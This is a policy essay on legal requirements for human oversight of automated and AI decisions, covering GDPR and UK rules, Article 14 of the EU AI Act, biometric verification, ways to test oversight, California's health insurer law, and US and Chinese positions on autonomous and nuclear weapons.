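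In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. Uber had the burden of proof, so poor records of the review counted against it.

Italy's data protection authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because riders could not properly challenge decisions made by its algorithms. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 after it automatically rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit and failed to explain the rejections adequately.

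These cases show that authorities can enforce the right, but not how many organisations comply with it. They also provide little evidence about whether human review improves decisions. A reviewer could have full authority, read the whole file and still overturn the wrong decisions, as most of the bail judges did.

### The UK's change in 2025

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. Organisations may now automate significant decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. An employer, for example, might rely on its legitimate interests where it previously needed one of the three exceptions. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

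People can still obtain human intervention and contest the result, and organisations must tell them about the decision. The UK has therefore moved from a ban with exceptions towards general permission with safeguards. People's protection now depends more on appealing, and on knowing they can.

The Act defines a solely automated decision more clearly than the GDPR does, as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and it requires organisations to consider how far profiling determined the outcome. Ministers can specify what counts as meaningful, so they could strengthen or weaken the protection without a new Act of Parliament.

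The EU may loosen its rule on automated decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal was still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR gives rights to the person affected by a decision, while the EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that develop AI systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers). Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public services. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

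According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to do five things:

- **Understand and monitor it.** They must be able to grasp its capacities and limitations and detect anomalies and unexpected performance.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** This applies especially to systems that provide information or recommendations for people's decisions.
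- **Interpret the output correctly.** The provider has to take account of the tools and methods available for this.
- **Reject the output.** In any particular situation, they must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse what it produces.
- **Stop it.** They must have a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

The duty on automation bias requires little. The students in Skitka's experiment followed most of their aid's wrong instructions even though they knew it made mistakes. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases an overseer handles in an hour and whether disagreeing with the system's output causes trouble with a manager.

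The stop duty assumes that a safe state exists. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that there may be no such state for agents that take irreversible actions. Halting an agent does not retrieve a confidential file it has already sent. They also doubt that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, particularly when several agents interact.

All five duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

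The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor the system, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty to carry out the oversight measures that the provider specified. But the Act does require deployers to follow the instructions for use, which must describe those measures. It also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing" the measures, which suggests that legislators expected deployers to implement them. A court could reasonably conclude that the duty exists, but until one does, a deployer that ignores the measures can argue that it had no duty to carry them out.

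Many agents may fall outside Article 14. The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended use, so a general coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can delete a company's database. Providers usually classify their own systems. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI, which found that nearly 40% of them did not fit clearly into a risk category.

### Two people for a biometric match

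Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

The word "separately" matters because the second person adds much less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. A recital, part of the explanatory text that accompanies the Act, suggests that it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. Those logs would show that two people had confirmed the match, but not whether the second already knew the first one's answer.

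The rule also has a large exception. EU or national law can lift it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider two checks disproportionate. A wrong match can do some of its worst damage in these settings, such as by leading to an arrest. A separate provision gives some protection, because no decision with an adverse legal effect may rest solely on the output of real-time police identification in public spaces. It reserves these decisions for people outright, though the word "solely" is open to the same argument as in the GDPR.

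### When the duties apply

Article 14 is not yet in application. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the new dates just before the original deadline:

| Type of system | Start date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
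| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool released in early 2027 for years without Article 14 applying to it. This gives companies a reason to release systems before the deadline and to avoid major redesigns afterwards, even ones that would make oversight easier.

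The same amendments softened a related training duty. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support this. The amendments kept the separate requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent.

Article 14 has no enforcement record because its duties have not started. National market surveillance authorities will enforce most of it. The Commission's AI Office will supervise many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but not, for example, those provided by law enforcement authorities. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. For a large company, the maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

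### Whether an automated overseer could comply

Article 14 requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee the system. In law, a natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company, so a second AI model cannot fill the role. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, likewise says in a non-binding guide that a person must be present at some point in the process and that people can never transfer control to the system completely.

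Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A provider could build an automated overseer into the system to detect anomalies, block dangerous actions and alert a person. Someone could then review the results in aggregate, change the limits and switch the system off. This human-in-command arrangement might satisfy the article if it suited the risks, but fully autonomous AI governance would not, because no person could intervene.

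The draft European standard *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. It also has a clause for systems in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. DIN, Germany's national standards body, published its version of the draft in August 2026 and took comments until October.

The standard could matter as much in practice as the article. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards can confer a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume that a provider following the standard complies with the duties it covers. If alerts were enough to meet the standard, a provider could comply by having a person review only what the program flags, and that person would see nothing the program missed. The draft also has clauses on testing for automation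 bias and on keeping biometric reviewers independent, so its final wording could require more than having a person present.

### Testing oversight before relying on it

It is easier to check whether a stop button exists than whether anyone would press it in time. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways of assessing compliance with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist that asks, for example, whether the overseer has received training and been warned about over-reliance. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correct the decision.

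A checklist is cheap, but oversight that does not work can still pass it. Trials give direct evidence, but they need specialist staff, and a result from a hospital may not apply to a bank. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, since a new model or a new team could change the result. Trials of fairness may lack an agreed right answer to test against, because definitions of fairness conflict. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running a trial when a checklist gives an unclear result.

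That order would miss the most worrying case, in which the checklist is complete and the overseer catches almost nothing. A small test of every high-risk arrangement would be safer. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that overseers catch at least 90% of a certain kind of error. If they catch 29 out of 29 planted errors, the regulator can be fairly confident, because overseers with a true catch rate of 90% would do this less than 5% of the time. That number is manageable for one kind of error, but testing takes more work if the regulator wants separate results for rare errors, which overseers have to encounter among many ordinary cases.

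Before the AI Act became law, Walter (2023) proposed mandatory tests of human oversight in *Human Oversight Done Right*. The simplest would compare outcomes under human oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. Walter also wanted to test whether feedback on past decisions helped, because it had improved people's performance in an experiment by Walter and colleagues. Explaining a biased algorithm had helped more people identify the bias but had not improved their decisions on average.

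If the tests showed that oversight failed to prevent harm or made it worse, Walter would have the law limit or prohibit reliance on that oversight. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine starts from a similar proposal for randomised trials but argues that if people cannot prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in its current form.

The right response depends on how the system performs without reviewers. If a program wrongly rejects 2% of applicants and reviewers raise this to 4%, removing the reviewers would reduce the harm. If the program wrongly rejects 20% and reviewers lower this only to 19%, removing them would not help, and the deployer should withdraw the program. Article 14 contains neither test. A provider may therefore be able to comply without showing that its human overseers catch any particular share of errors.

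### California's rule on insurers

Under a California law in force since January 2025, an AI system or other software tool used by a health insurer may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision. They must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

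The ban still lets software approve care. The benefits example divided decisions the same way, since only an official could refuse a claim.

Requiring a person to make a decision does not guarantee that they think about the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed refusals of more than 300,000 claims in two months, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. The software involved matched diagnoses to procedures, which does not require advanced AI.

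California's list of what the professional must consider would make such a practice hard to defend. To enforce that requirement, though, the regulator needs more than the signature. It also needs records of what the professional opened and for how long. The law helps by making the tools open to inspection and requiring insurers to review the tools' performance periodically.

Showing that the rule works would require evidence from the decisions themselves. California patients can appeal a refusal to independent medical reviewers, and in recent years they have obtained the care they wanted in roughly seven out of ten cases. Like the reversal figures for social media platforms, this figure covers only contested decisions, so it is not an error rate for all refusals. A better test would be for independent doctors to judge a random sample of refusals from before and after January 2025.

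### Weapons

Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's main rule on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though it is often described that way. The directive dates from 2012, and the department revised it in January 2023.

The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A commander could therefore exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kinds of target to activate one, without approving each attack. The word "appropriate" allows for missile defences that must react within seconds, but it also makes a breach hard to identify.

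The procedure is more specific than the standard. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and the department must test them under realistic conditions. Some weapons are exempt, including some defensive systems that people supervise, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

Because this is internal policy, the department can change it without a vote in Congress. Congress has responded by requiring notice of any change and annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Those reports can show whether the reviews took place, but tests and records of actual use would be better evidence of whether commanders understood a weapon well enough to exercise judgment over it.

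### Nuclear weapons and the US–China statements

US policy is stricter on nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment to people like Petrov, who assess a warning before it reaches those who decide.

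In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement is narrower than the US policy because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. A leader could still decide within minutes based on an AI system's false warning. It is also a political statement that doesn't define control or include a way to verify it.

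Presidents Trump and Xi may have made a broader commitment when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is a general principle with no specific rule for weapons.

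Without a text, nobody outside the talks can tell what "involved" means. If a person must approve each attack, the agreement would conflict with Directive 3000.09, which lets a weapon choose targets after a commander activates it. If activating the weapon is enough, the agreement would allow almost everything the directive allows. Compliance with even a precise text would be hard to verify, because the same drone could wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on software that neither country is likely to let the other inspect.
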